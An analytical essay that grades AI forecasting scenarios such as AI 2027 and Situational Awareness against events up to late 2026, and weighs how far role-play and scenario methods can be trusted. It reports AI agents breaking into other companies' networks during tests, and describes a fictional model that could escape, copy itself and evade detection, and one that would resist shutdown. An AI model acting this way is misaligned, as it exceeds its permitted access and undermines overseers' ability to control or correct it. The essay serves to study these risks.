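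The evaluator's impression was that Kokotajlo predicted technology better than society, and his worst errors were about society. He expected AI propaganda to become so effective that by 2026 the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia would each have their own internet. He now thinks he was probably wrong, partly because American technology companies stopped trying to steer political debate, but he also says outsiders can't measure how much hidden influence AI has. His story also mentions "Harris' election" in 2024 in passing, but Donald Trump won that election.

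### Money came faster than benchmark scores

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their scenario. At that rate, a gain that takes six months in the scenario takes a little over nine in reality. They raised the figure to about 75 percent in July, after more data had come in.

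The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by subject and got between 58 and 66 percent. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, though they consider this a worse measure. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) had estimated that events in autumn 2025 were only about a month behind the scenario, and noted that the predictions up to then were the easiest to verify.

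Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) adds revenue figures for 2026. The table combines these with the authors' own grades and METR's measurements.

| Prediction | Scenario | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | AI 2027 | Late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly too low |
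| The leading company earns $38 billion a year | AI 2027 | September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion | Much too low |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | AI 2027 | Mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% | Too high |
| A company is worth $500 billion | AI 2027 | June 2025 | OpenAI was, by October 2025 | Four months early |
| AI makes algorithms improve 50% faster | AI 2027 | Early 2026 | The authors judged this behind schedule | Too early |
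| AI speeds up research 1.5 to 2 times | Situational Awareness | 2026 or 2027 | About 1.7 times at Anthropic in late 2026, on one estimate | On track |
| AI completes coding tasks that take people years | AI 2027 | March 2027 | Up to 27 hours in November 2026 | Open, but far off |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher | Situational Awareness | About 2027 | Not yet | Open |

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that computing power grew mostly on schedule in 2025, with the possible exception of the largest single training run. In the story, a public model in late 2025 was trained with 10²⁷ calculations. They estimate that no company had trained a model with much more computing power than GPT-4.5, which was released that February, but they are very unsure because companies no longer reveal such figures. Their grading does not cover the scenario's boldest predictions for data centres, which are that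 by the end of 2026 AI uses 38 gigawatts of power worldwide, including 6 at the leading company.

AI revenue grew faster than in a scenario many readers thought extreme. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but weaker evidence that AI can replace researchers, which the scenario's plot depends on.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of the scenario's descriptive claims on pace as well, but such claims are easy to grade generously. They rated "In 2025, AIs function more like employees" as fairly accurate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the same agents but lists a similar claim, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, as a miss.

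### How long a task can AI complete?

The AI Futures Project wrote that if the trend in task length kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could succeed 80 percent of the time on "software tasks that would take a skilled human years to complete". In METR's measurements from November 2026, the best public models completed tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, and task length was doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

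A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long as 27 hours. That is just over six doublings, which would take about 22 months at the current rate, so AI would reach one-year tasks in autumn 2028 at 50 percent reliability and later at 80 percent. The prediction for March 2027 will therefore fail unless progress speeds up abruptly within months. Task length was on schedule when Lifland and Kokotajlo checked it in February 2026, but the curve they used stays low for a long time and then rises steeply, so being on schedule early is weak evidence that progress will match the steep part.

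METR's tasks may also overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. AI 2027 implied that AI could complete, with 80 percent success, tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI observed and 114 times as long as Google observed. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times the observed lengths, respectively.

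This is the strongest evidence that AI is progressing more slowly than the scenario predicts, because the plot depends on real work inside an AI company rather than test scores. But AI that can only do short tasks may still speed up research a lot if people can divide their work into short tasks. The same is true of Agent-1 in the scenario, which is compared to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management".

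METR also tried tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI 2027 describes the same unevenness. Its Agent-3 codes better than any human in March 2027, but still has trouble deciding what to study next, because such decisions take a long time to prove right or wrong. In the scenario, AI overcomes this weakness within months, which has yet to be tested.

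### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Both Situational Awareness and AI 2027 rely on an intelligence explosion. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought AI's help with AI research was behind the AI 2027 schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. The evidence changed in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

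METR had unusual access to Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

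*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's figures that AI was making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast, and that this put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. A rough calculation gives a smaller lead. In the scenario, AI speeds up only the improvement of algorithms, which accounts for about half of progress. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms must therefore improve about 2.4 times as fast, since half of 2.4 plus half of 1 is 1.7. The scenario passes that point around the end of 2026, two or three months after METR's assessment.

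METR's central estimate supports the scenario, but its full range is also compatible with a much slower course. If AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration, the low estimate of 1.3 means algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast. The scenario reaches that rate in early 2026, so reality would be more than half a year behind it. On the same assumption, the high estimate of 3 means algorithms improve 4.2 times as fast, which would put reality about five months ahead.

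### Dates moved later, then earlier

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their AI 2027 co-authors moved their forecasts later for most of 2025. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The group uses this term for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By April, his median was mid-2028 and Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August moved the dates slightly earlier again and added estimates based on company revenue and the speedup of coding.

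The November update was much larger and concerned a later milestone, AI that can replace a company's human researchers as well as its engineers. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen before 2029, the earliest forecast on the team. In November, all the authors expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

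Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations of recent trends mostly gave dates in the second half of 2027, though one based on employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. The team also used its existing model, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those was February 2027, or later if AI's contribution had been small as recently as May.

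Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a 1.7-times speedup by November at under 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues have not worked out why the model was so wrong. Either the model was poor or METR's estimate is too high, and both are reasons to treat the new dates with caution. Most of the change also rests on one assessment of one company. Lifland and colleagues are also promoting a cause, since they use the change to argue for an urgent pause.

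These forecasters are easier to trust than those who never admit a mistake, because they publish such reversals, but that doesn't make their latest date more accurate. A government that planned around each update would have slowed its preparations in 2025 and rushed them in 2026.

### Who was wrong, and in which direction

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, as the AI Futures Project did in 2025. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

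The largest errors were in predictions about mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Eric Schmidt, co-author of the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

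Todd was too cautious himself. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. He says this was partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. A METR researcher reports in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts for 2026 she made on 14 January already looked much too conservative a month later.

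Todd now thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Overall, forecasters mainly underestimated what AI could do, and were more accurate about how slowly it would change the wider economy.

### Governments followed the scripts less closely

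The record on relations between states is thinner, because many of the predicted events are secret or not yet due.

| Prediction | Scenario | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial American AI secrets reach China | Situational Awareness | Mid-2026 | Unknown |
| China nationalises AI research and builds one guarded zone | AI 2027 | From mid-2026 | Apparently wrong |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | AI 2027 | Mid-2026 | Uncertain because of hidden chips |
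| China steals the leading model | AI 2027 | February 2027 | Not due |
| The US tightens chip controls further | AI 2027 | August 2027 | Happened in 2026 |
| China's approaches on arms control "lead nowhere" | AI 2027 | August 2027 | Leaders began talks on AI in May 2026 |
| The US government takes charge of the laboratories | Situational Awareness | 2027 or 2028 | Not due; limited intervention so far |

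Outsiders may be unable to tell whether Aschenbrenner's prediction about the theft of secrets came true, because a successful spy leaves no public evidence and even the company may not know. The theft in AI 2027 will be easier to check if it happens as described, because in that scenario the company detects it and tells the White House.

**China's AI effort.** In AI 2027, China's leader "finally commits fully to the big AI push" in mid-2026, and a single group of researchers then uses almost half of the country's AI computing power. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security instead described a messy mixture of Chinese efforts. A secret programme could exist, but one that took half the country's chips and its best researchers would be hard to hide.

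China's share of computing power is difficult to estimate because some of its chips are smuggled in or located abroad. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that advanced Nvidia chips, which the US had not approved for export to China, were running in at least two data centres linked to a blacklisted company. This supports the scenario's account of how China gets its chips, but not its figure of 12 percent for China's share.

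By late November 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China and had halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The American rules that led to this are meant to stop Chinese companies from using chips in other countries' data centres. In the scenario, the US tightens its controls in August 2027, when the White House realises that an intelligence explosion is under way. The real US government acted about nine months earlier, and not in response to an intelligence explosion.

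In Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese leaders ordered a channel for talks on AI. AI 2027 has nothing like it in that year. A channel is far from a treaty, and the two governments may still refuse each other's proposals when more is at stake. But they would start from a better position than the governments in the story, whose diplomats only begin to think about arms control in the middle of the crisis.

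Aschenbrenner expected officials to become frightened in 2026 or 2027 and the AI companies then to merge their work under government direction. Officials have become frightened. The White House has worked with companies on secret safety measures, and the government has suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. But the companies are still rivals in the private sector, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public, which makes a voluntary merger harder. Aschenbrenner's forecast allows until 2028 for the merger.

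### Agents that broke out, and a report about a ship

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI systems had broken into other companies' networks during routine internal tests. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) compares this to a guided missile that veers off course after people have launched it. In AI 2027, the safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. Real systems showed the hacking part of this ability about half a year earlier than the scenario predicted, and outside the test environment.

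The incidents were less serious than the escape the fictional safety team worries about. Biddle describes software working to complete a task that engineers had given it, with no sign that it was trying to survive or spread. The incidents still show that a company can lose control of an agent that has no hidden plan.

Public alarm also came earlier than in AI 2027, where most people learn in October 2027, from a leaked memo, that the leading system may be dangerous. By September 2026, companies had disclosed the break-ins, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and members of Congress had proposed an emergency "kill switch" and a halt to AI development. If the scenario's race does begin in 2027, voters and legislators will already be watching. That could lead to more caution, or to rushed laws that do little.

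Biddle's main subject is a different incident, which CNN reported on 18 September. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

Biddle's article in The Intercept took the story from CNN, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence. The article's headline also goes further than the reported facts. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a grave provocation, but a war would have required China to retaliate and both sides to keep escalating.

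If CNN's account is right, AI has come closest to causing a clash between the two countries when an official trusted a false document. The incident involved no race, theft or superintelligence. Neither Situational Awareness nor AI 2027 centres on an accident like this, though RAND's Cold War 2 warns that a misjudgement could start a war. Requiring analysts to check AI-written intelligence against its original sources would address this danger, whatever happens with AGI.

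### What a good record can show

People remember Kokotajlo's 2021 story because much of it came true. Scott Alexander, who helped write the later scenario AI 2027, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "he got it all right", then listed some exceptions. A scenario that people single out after it succeeds looks more impressive than it is. If 100 people write scenarios and each has a 3 percent chance of doing this well by luck, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will.

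Luck is at most part of the explanation, because few people published anything so detailed in 2021. Kokotajlo challenged critics to find a story from that year that was as specific and more accurate. He wrote his for a workshop where others were also meant to write one, and grading all the workshop's stories would be a fairer test than grading his alone.

AI 2027 and Situational Awareness became famous before anyone could know how accurate they were, so their records suffer less from this problem. But both assume rapid progress and were bound to look good in a period of rapid progress, so their successes are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

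The AI Forecast Ledger follows the loudest public predictions about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 came true. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so this sample probably makes forecasters look worse than they are.

Accurate predictions about capability make the catastrophes more plausible in one respect, because most of the catastrophes require very capable AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of superhuman AI by 2030, and a 10 percent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. Her estimate of the overall risk is 2 percent. If the record of predictions leads her to raise the chance of superhuman AI to 60 percent, her estimate of the overall risk rises to 6 percent, even though she has learned nothing about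 whether such AI would cause a catastrophe.

The accurate predictions so far are little help in estimating the probability of catastrophe. AI 2027's two endings, one with human extinction and one without, share every event up to October 2027, so an accurate forecast of revenue or coding ability in 2026 supports both equally. Kokotajlo told Collier that his earlier success should count for something, "but not infinite". His 2021 story went from text predictors to agents, while AI 2027 adds vast organisations of AI systems, new designs and an intelligence explosion.

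Evidence about what advanced AI systems want, and whether people can control them, would do more to distinguish the two endings. One of Kokotajlo's better predictions suggests that this evidence may be hard to interpret. He wrote that researchers would set traps in 2025 to see whether AI systems behaved treacherously, and that the results would be confusing enough to support "pretty much any conclusion". Collier thinks this happened a lot.

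## What the efforts share and how far their methods can be trusted

Governments have to decide how seriously to take these works before the remaining dates in them have passed, so they have to judge the methods. The works differ widely in how much of their content could ever be proved wrong by events.

| Effort | Who made it | Who took part | Paths | Probabilities | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
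| Intelligence Rising | Researchers at three universities | AI company staff, students, think-tank researchers, insurers | A new one each session | Only dice odds inside the game | The pace of AI on the technology tree |
| Situational Awareness | One former OpenAI researcher | Nobody else | One main path | None for the whole path | Dates for AGI and a government project |
| AI 2027 | Five authors | Players in about 25 exercises, over 100 commenters | One, with two endings | In the supplements | Events month by month through 2027 |
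| RAND's eight futures | RAND | 26 interviewees | Eight | None | Very little, since they have no dates |
| CFG's scenarios | A think tank in Brussels | 20 experts | Ten endings | None | Events from 2025 to 2032 |
| RAND's "Day After" exercises | RAND | Officials and analysts | A fixed two-step script for each crisis | None | Whether governments lack the abilities players asked for |
| Tournament and expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters, experts, the public | No story | Yes | Questions with near deadlines |
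| Payne's nuclear crises | One academic | Three language models | 21 games | None | Reruns with the published code |

Situational Awareness and AI 2027 had the greatest risk of being wrong because they gave dates. They are also among the best-known works in the table, and neither gives a probability for the full course of events it describes.

### Agreement among people who know each other

Most of the games and scenarios describe a race between the United States and China, the theft of an American model, governments that act late, and a trailing state that considers attacking the leader. This agreement would be strong evidence if the authors had reached it independently. Suppose five authors predict the theft, and each author is twice as likely to predict a theft that will happen as one that won't. Five independent predictions multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which raises a reader's probability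 of theft from 50 percent to 97 percent. If four of the authors took the idea from the fifth, the odds only double, and the probability rises to 67 percent.

These works are connected through their writers and sources. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner and RAND, and RAND's eight futures cite both Situational Awareness and AI 2027. CFG consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, and used Kokotajlo's 2021 story to decide which factors to follow, such as the supply of computing power and competition between organisations. Its staff joined the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group of researchers who met regularly to criticise each other's scenarios. This criticism probably improves each scenario, but it also makes them more alike.

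Similarly, Kokotajlo supported a later variant of AI 2027 by citing exercises that start from AI 2027's own plot. News coverage can also appear to confirm a result. In 2025 Axios wrote that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, although the game's designers had built a race into it.

Some of the shared storylines have better support from outside this circle than others.

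Players of Intelligence Rising were stealing each other's research from 2020 onwards, years before Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team published their stories about AI theft. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Kokotajlo called the theft of a leading model "quite plausible" because industrial espionage happens all the time. A reader can accept that reasoning without believing anything about superintelligence, but it is much stronger evidence that someone would attempt a theft than that the theft would have the consequences the stories describe.

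American AI companies are clearly competing. Kokotajlo (2026) told senators in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other towards superintelligence. The evidence that China is in the same race is weaker. CNAS, which studied Chinese policy directly, doubted that AGI was China's guiding goal, and the Chinese project that AI 2027 placed in mid-2026 has apparently not appeared.

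The rules of Intelligence Rising encourage governments to act late, while Aschenbrenner infers from two historical cases that they will. In RAND's exercises, European officials lacked the means to test a dangerous model, which separately supports the idea that governments are unprepared. But unprepared governments can still act, and Washington tightened its chip controls earlier than AI 2027 predicted.

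Hendrycks and colleagues, RAND, CFG and players in Intelligence Rising all arrive at an attack by the side that is behind in AI, mostly because they assume the leader is about to gain permanent control over everyone else. If Fearon is right that AGI would not let its owner disarm a nuclear power, the motive for attack is weaker in all of them.

Superforecasters have the fewest ties to this community of any group in the table, and they gave the lowest probabilities of catastrophe. They also underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, so having fewer ties has not made them reliable on every part of the question.

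### Can role-play predict real decisions?

Avin and colleagues partly based their case for AI games on experiments in which role-players predicted the outcome of real conflicts. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, ran the most detailed of these experiments, giving three groups the same written descriptions of six real disputes. One group simply judged what would happen. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, used whatever approach they liked. A third group acted the disputes out. For each dispute, all three groups chose from the same short list of possible decisions, which included the one the real parties had made.

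In one dispute, nurses had gone on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Green formed 22 groups of five people, most of them students, with two playing management, two the union and one a mediator. Each player read their role before reading about the dispute. The two sides then negotiated, and if they had not agreed after 30 minutes they had to accept the mediator's help. Eighteen of the groups chose the settlement that the real parties had reached.

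The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each dispute. "Chance" is the score from picking at random.

| Dispute | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seek financial support from a government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Two businesses consider a joint distribution scheme | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
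| A steel company's managers decide on new plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company's board decides about a disputed drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Role-players beat unaided judgement in all six disputes. If each dispute were a coin toss between two equally good methods, that would happen only once in 64 tries. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because the 158 role-play forecasts cover just six events and their accuracy ranged from 29 to 82 percent.

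Green's *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004) extended the work to eight disputes, five of them from earlier research. Role-play forecasts were right 62 percent of the time, nearly the same as before. The game theorists' small advantage disappeared: they were right 31 percent of the time, and students using unaided judgement were right 32 percent of the time.

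The comparison with game theory is weak because it tested game theorists in a hurry more than it tested the theory. Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and only 21 sent forecasts. They spent about 40 minutes on each dispute, and economics students who rated their explanations for signs of game theory gave them an average of 2.2 out of 10. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts was "not what game theory is good at". The experiment therefore doesn't discredit a model like Root's, which is meant to explain why rivals end up sabotaging each other.

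J. Scott Armstrong's *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) argued that the design, if anything, favored game theory. The game theorists did best on the drug company dispute, where only the board was present and nobody played the consumers. In the five disputes where people with conflicting roles faced each other, game theorists were right 28 percent of the time, no better than chance, while role-players were right 61 percent of the time. Armstrong had advocated role-play for years and had supplied the data for four of the six disputes, so his comment does not replace an independent replication.

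Armstrong and Green also wrote most of the descriptions themselves, and Armstrong made up details for the drug case to bring out how extreme it was. Someone who knows how a conflict ended may unintentionally include clues to the outcome. All three kinds of forecaster would have seen these clues, so the clues could more easily inflate everyone's accuracy than explain the gap between the methods.

These results support a fairly narrow use of games about AI. Several groups acting out a crisis will probably predict the next decision better than one analyst thinking alone, if the crisis has already begun, its main parties are known, and someone can describe it accurately. This would also be cheap, since Green estimated that ten role-play forecasts of one conflict cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, most of it spent writing the description. A user who ran many groups and took the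 majority answer would have predicted the real decision in five of the six disputes.

RAND's "Day After" exercises are most like the drug company case, because every player advises the same President and nobody plays the adversary. In that case, role-play still beat unaided judgement, but it lost the advantage that seems to come from opponents reacting to each other. RAND could test the effect of an adversary by adding a Chinese team to some sessions of Two Moonshots and comparing the recommendations with those from the other sessions.

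Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise depart further from Green's design. Their players make many decisions in sequence without a fixed list of options, and after the first turn they respond to situations the facilitator invents. If role-players were right about each decision 62 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, they would get five in a row right only 9 percent of the time. None of Green's six disputes involved a conflict between states or a decision about war.

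### Why a detailed story seems likely

A long chain of events is less likely than any one event in it, but people often judge the chain more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because whenever it happens, the first happens too. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47 percent for the invasion and break together and 0.14 percent for the break alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which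 made the break easier to imagine.

AI 2027 gives reasons of this kind throughout, so a reader who finds each step likely may overestimate the chance of the whole story. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Even at 90 percent a step, it is only about 35 percent.

The writers have never claimed that their exact story will happen. AI Futures Project says it tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this meant depicting one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo complained on the Lawfare podcast that very few people think about superintelligence through concrete stories. The writers' defence of this approach has two parts, and the arithmetic affects each differently.

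Writing out a scenario in detail exposes gaps that a general argument hides, as Kahn maintained in the 1960s. This is useful however likely the scenario is. By writing theirs this way, Kokotajlo's team noticed that a long pause was hard to make believable and that Agent-4 would probably have resisted being shut down.

A path also stands for a family of similar paths. The outcome of AI 2027 depends little on whether China steals the model in February or June, or on whether the committee has ten members or twelve. Suppose only four of the ten steps matter: AI automates AI research, the leader's margin is small, the system is misaligned, and the people in charge keep using it. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the family has a 41 percent chance, nearly four times the chance of all ten steps happening.

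This reply is sound only if the writers say beforehand which steps matter. Otherwise a sympathetic reader can later count almost any AI crisis as a version of the scenario, and a hostile one can reject the whole scenario because it got a company's revenue wrong. A short list of essential steps, with a probability for each, would let readers work out the overall probability themselves and give critics specific claims to dispute. The AI Futures Project's supplements do some of this for the arrival of superhuman AI, but much less for the political decisions that determine which of the two endings occurs.

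Games have a similar problem. Each session produces one vivid sequence of events, and players remember how each event led to the next. Running a game many times helps only if someone counts the outcomes, which Intelligence Rising's facilitators did not do systematically.

### What nearly all of them leave out

Most countries appear in these works as territory, customers or allies. Intelligence Rising has teams for only two governments, and players in RAND's "Day After" exercises advise the American President. Many of the stories include a war over Taiwan, but players rarely represent its government. A Taiwanese team might destroy its factories, surrender them or bargain with both sides, and each choice would change the race. The exercises in Europe, CFG's scenarios and the Canadian workshop partly correct this, though mainly for rich allies of the United States.

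A clear Chinese lead is also rare, and CFG's method ruled it out, apparently by accident. CFG excluded the 64 of its 512 combinations in which there is no treaty, one developer is at least a year ahead of everybody else, and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. It considered those conditions contradictory, but they are compatible if the leading developer is Chinese, because an American developer that is behind also counts as less than a year ahead.

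Small companies get little attention, although they came to build many of the best systems. A game with four teams can't easily show what happens when a tenth company releases a powerful model for anyone to download. CFG and the 2026 variant of AI 2027 both included more developers, which changed the plot considerably.

Public opinion is a more serious omission, because it has already mattered. By autumn 2026, AI companies were planning for a public revolt. CFG's original list of 25 factors included a public backlash, defined as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to stop AI progress completely. CFG dropped it from the final nine because a backlash works through other factors on the list, such as the chance of a treaty. Job losses and a widespread belief that AI is conscious also didn't make the final nine. The shorter list kept the method manageable, but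 it gave less attention to voters, who may force decisions on governments.

Few scenarios describe slow or uneventful futures, because people who expect AI to be an ordinary technology have less motive to write them. AI has moved fast, so this gap has done readers little harm so far. The lack of scenarios about ordinary accidents, such as the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, may do more harm.

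Another problem is that too few people can portray Chinese leaders well. Green's results are somewhat reassuring, since students who had never run a union or a steel company still made many of the right decisions. Putting people chosen as "natural leaders" and "quantitative analysis experts" into the matching roles at the steel company barely helped, as five of those eight groups were right, compared with five of the other nine. But the students could at least imagine the working lives of the people they played. It is less clear whether an American student can reason like a member of the Politburo, and language models trained largely on Western texts don't solve this problem. Organisers could learn how much this affects their results by giving the same Chinese role to groups from Beijing, Singapore and Washington and comparing what they do.

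### Changed minds and changed plans

Evidence that these works influence people is easier to find than evidence that they improve people's decisions. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw players change their views, but the separate evaluation that Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised does not appear to have been published. The facilitators' impressions can't show whether the change lasted, or whether players who already feared an AI race became more comfortable talking about it.

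Research on other subjects gives a reason for caution. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested AI-personalised stories about satellites and science funding. The stories made distant risks feel closer, but they changed attitudes less reliably. The researchers also checked whether participants said the task had only confirmed what they already believed. Surveys of people who play AI games should include the same check.

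Random assignment can separate a text's effect from the views of the people who choose to read it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage from Situational Awareness, from one of two other warnings about technology, or from a WIRED article that avoided AGI and existential risk, and then asked them questions. This design can measure a change of opinion straight after reading, but not what an expert does at work the following year.

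AI 2027 has reached people in power, including Vice President Vance, and Rodriguez and Cox put its readership in the millions. In 2025 an interviewer asked Vance whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, and worried that China would carry on. Some admirers of the scenario were glad that he treated a pause as conceivable, while others thought he had taken from it only the need to beat China. A warning about a race can persuade readers that their country should speed up, and critics feared that Aschenbrenner's essays would have the same effect.

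On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He gave about even odds that AI companies would automate their research by the end of 2028, and warned that people would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, dependent on explanations that the AIs wrote. The invitation shows that legislators were paying attention, but not that the scenario changed anyone's vote, especially in a month when real AI break-ins and a resignation at Anthropic were in the news.

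It is even harder to find a policy that anyone has traced to one of these works. The closest case is the American commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the commission might have made it without Aschenbrenner. Britain announced work on serious AI incidents after its AI Security Institute helped run exercises in Europe. The exercises may have influenced the announcement, but a simpler explanation is that both were responses to the same growing danger.

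Even an accurate exercise can fail to change a decision. In the late 1990s the New Zealand company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of rival electricity generators. The way they behaved in the game clashed so badly with how they thought the market should work that they ignored it. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had predicted the future, as they found out "to our cost".

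A government could test whether its exercises do any better by randomly choosing half of a group of officials to play an AI crisis, then putting the whole group through a different simulated crisis six months later. Judges who did not know who had played the first time would record whether each official warned allies in time, asked who had checked the technical claims, and kept a channel to Beijing open. If the two halves performed equally well, the players had learned little they could use from the first exercise, even if they felt strongly about it.
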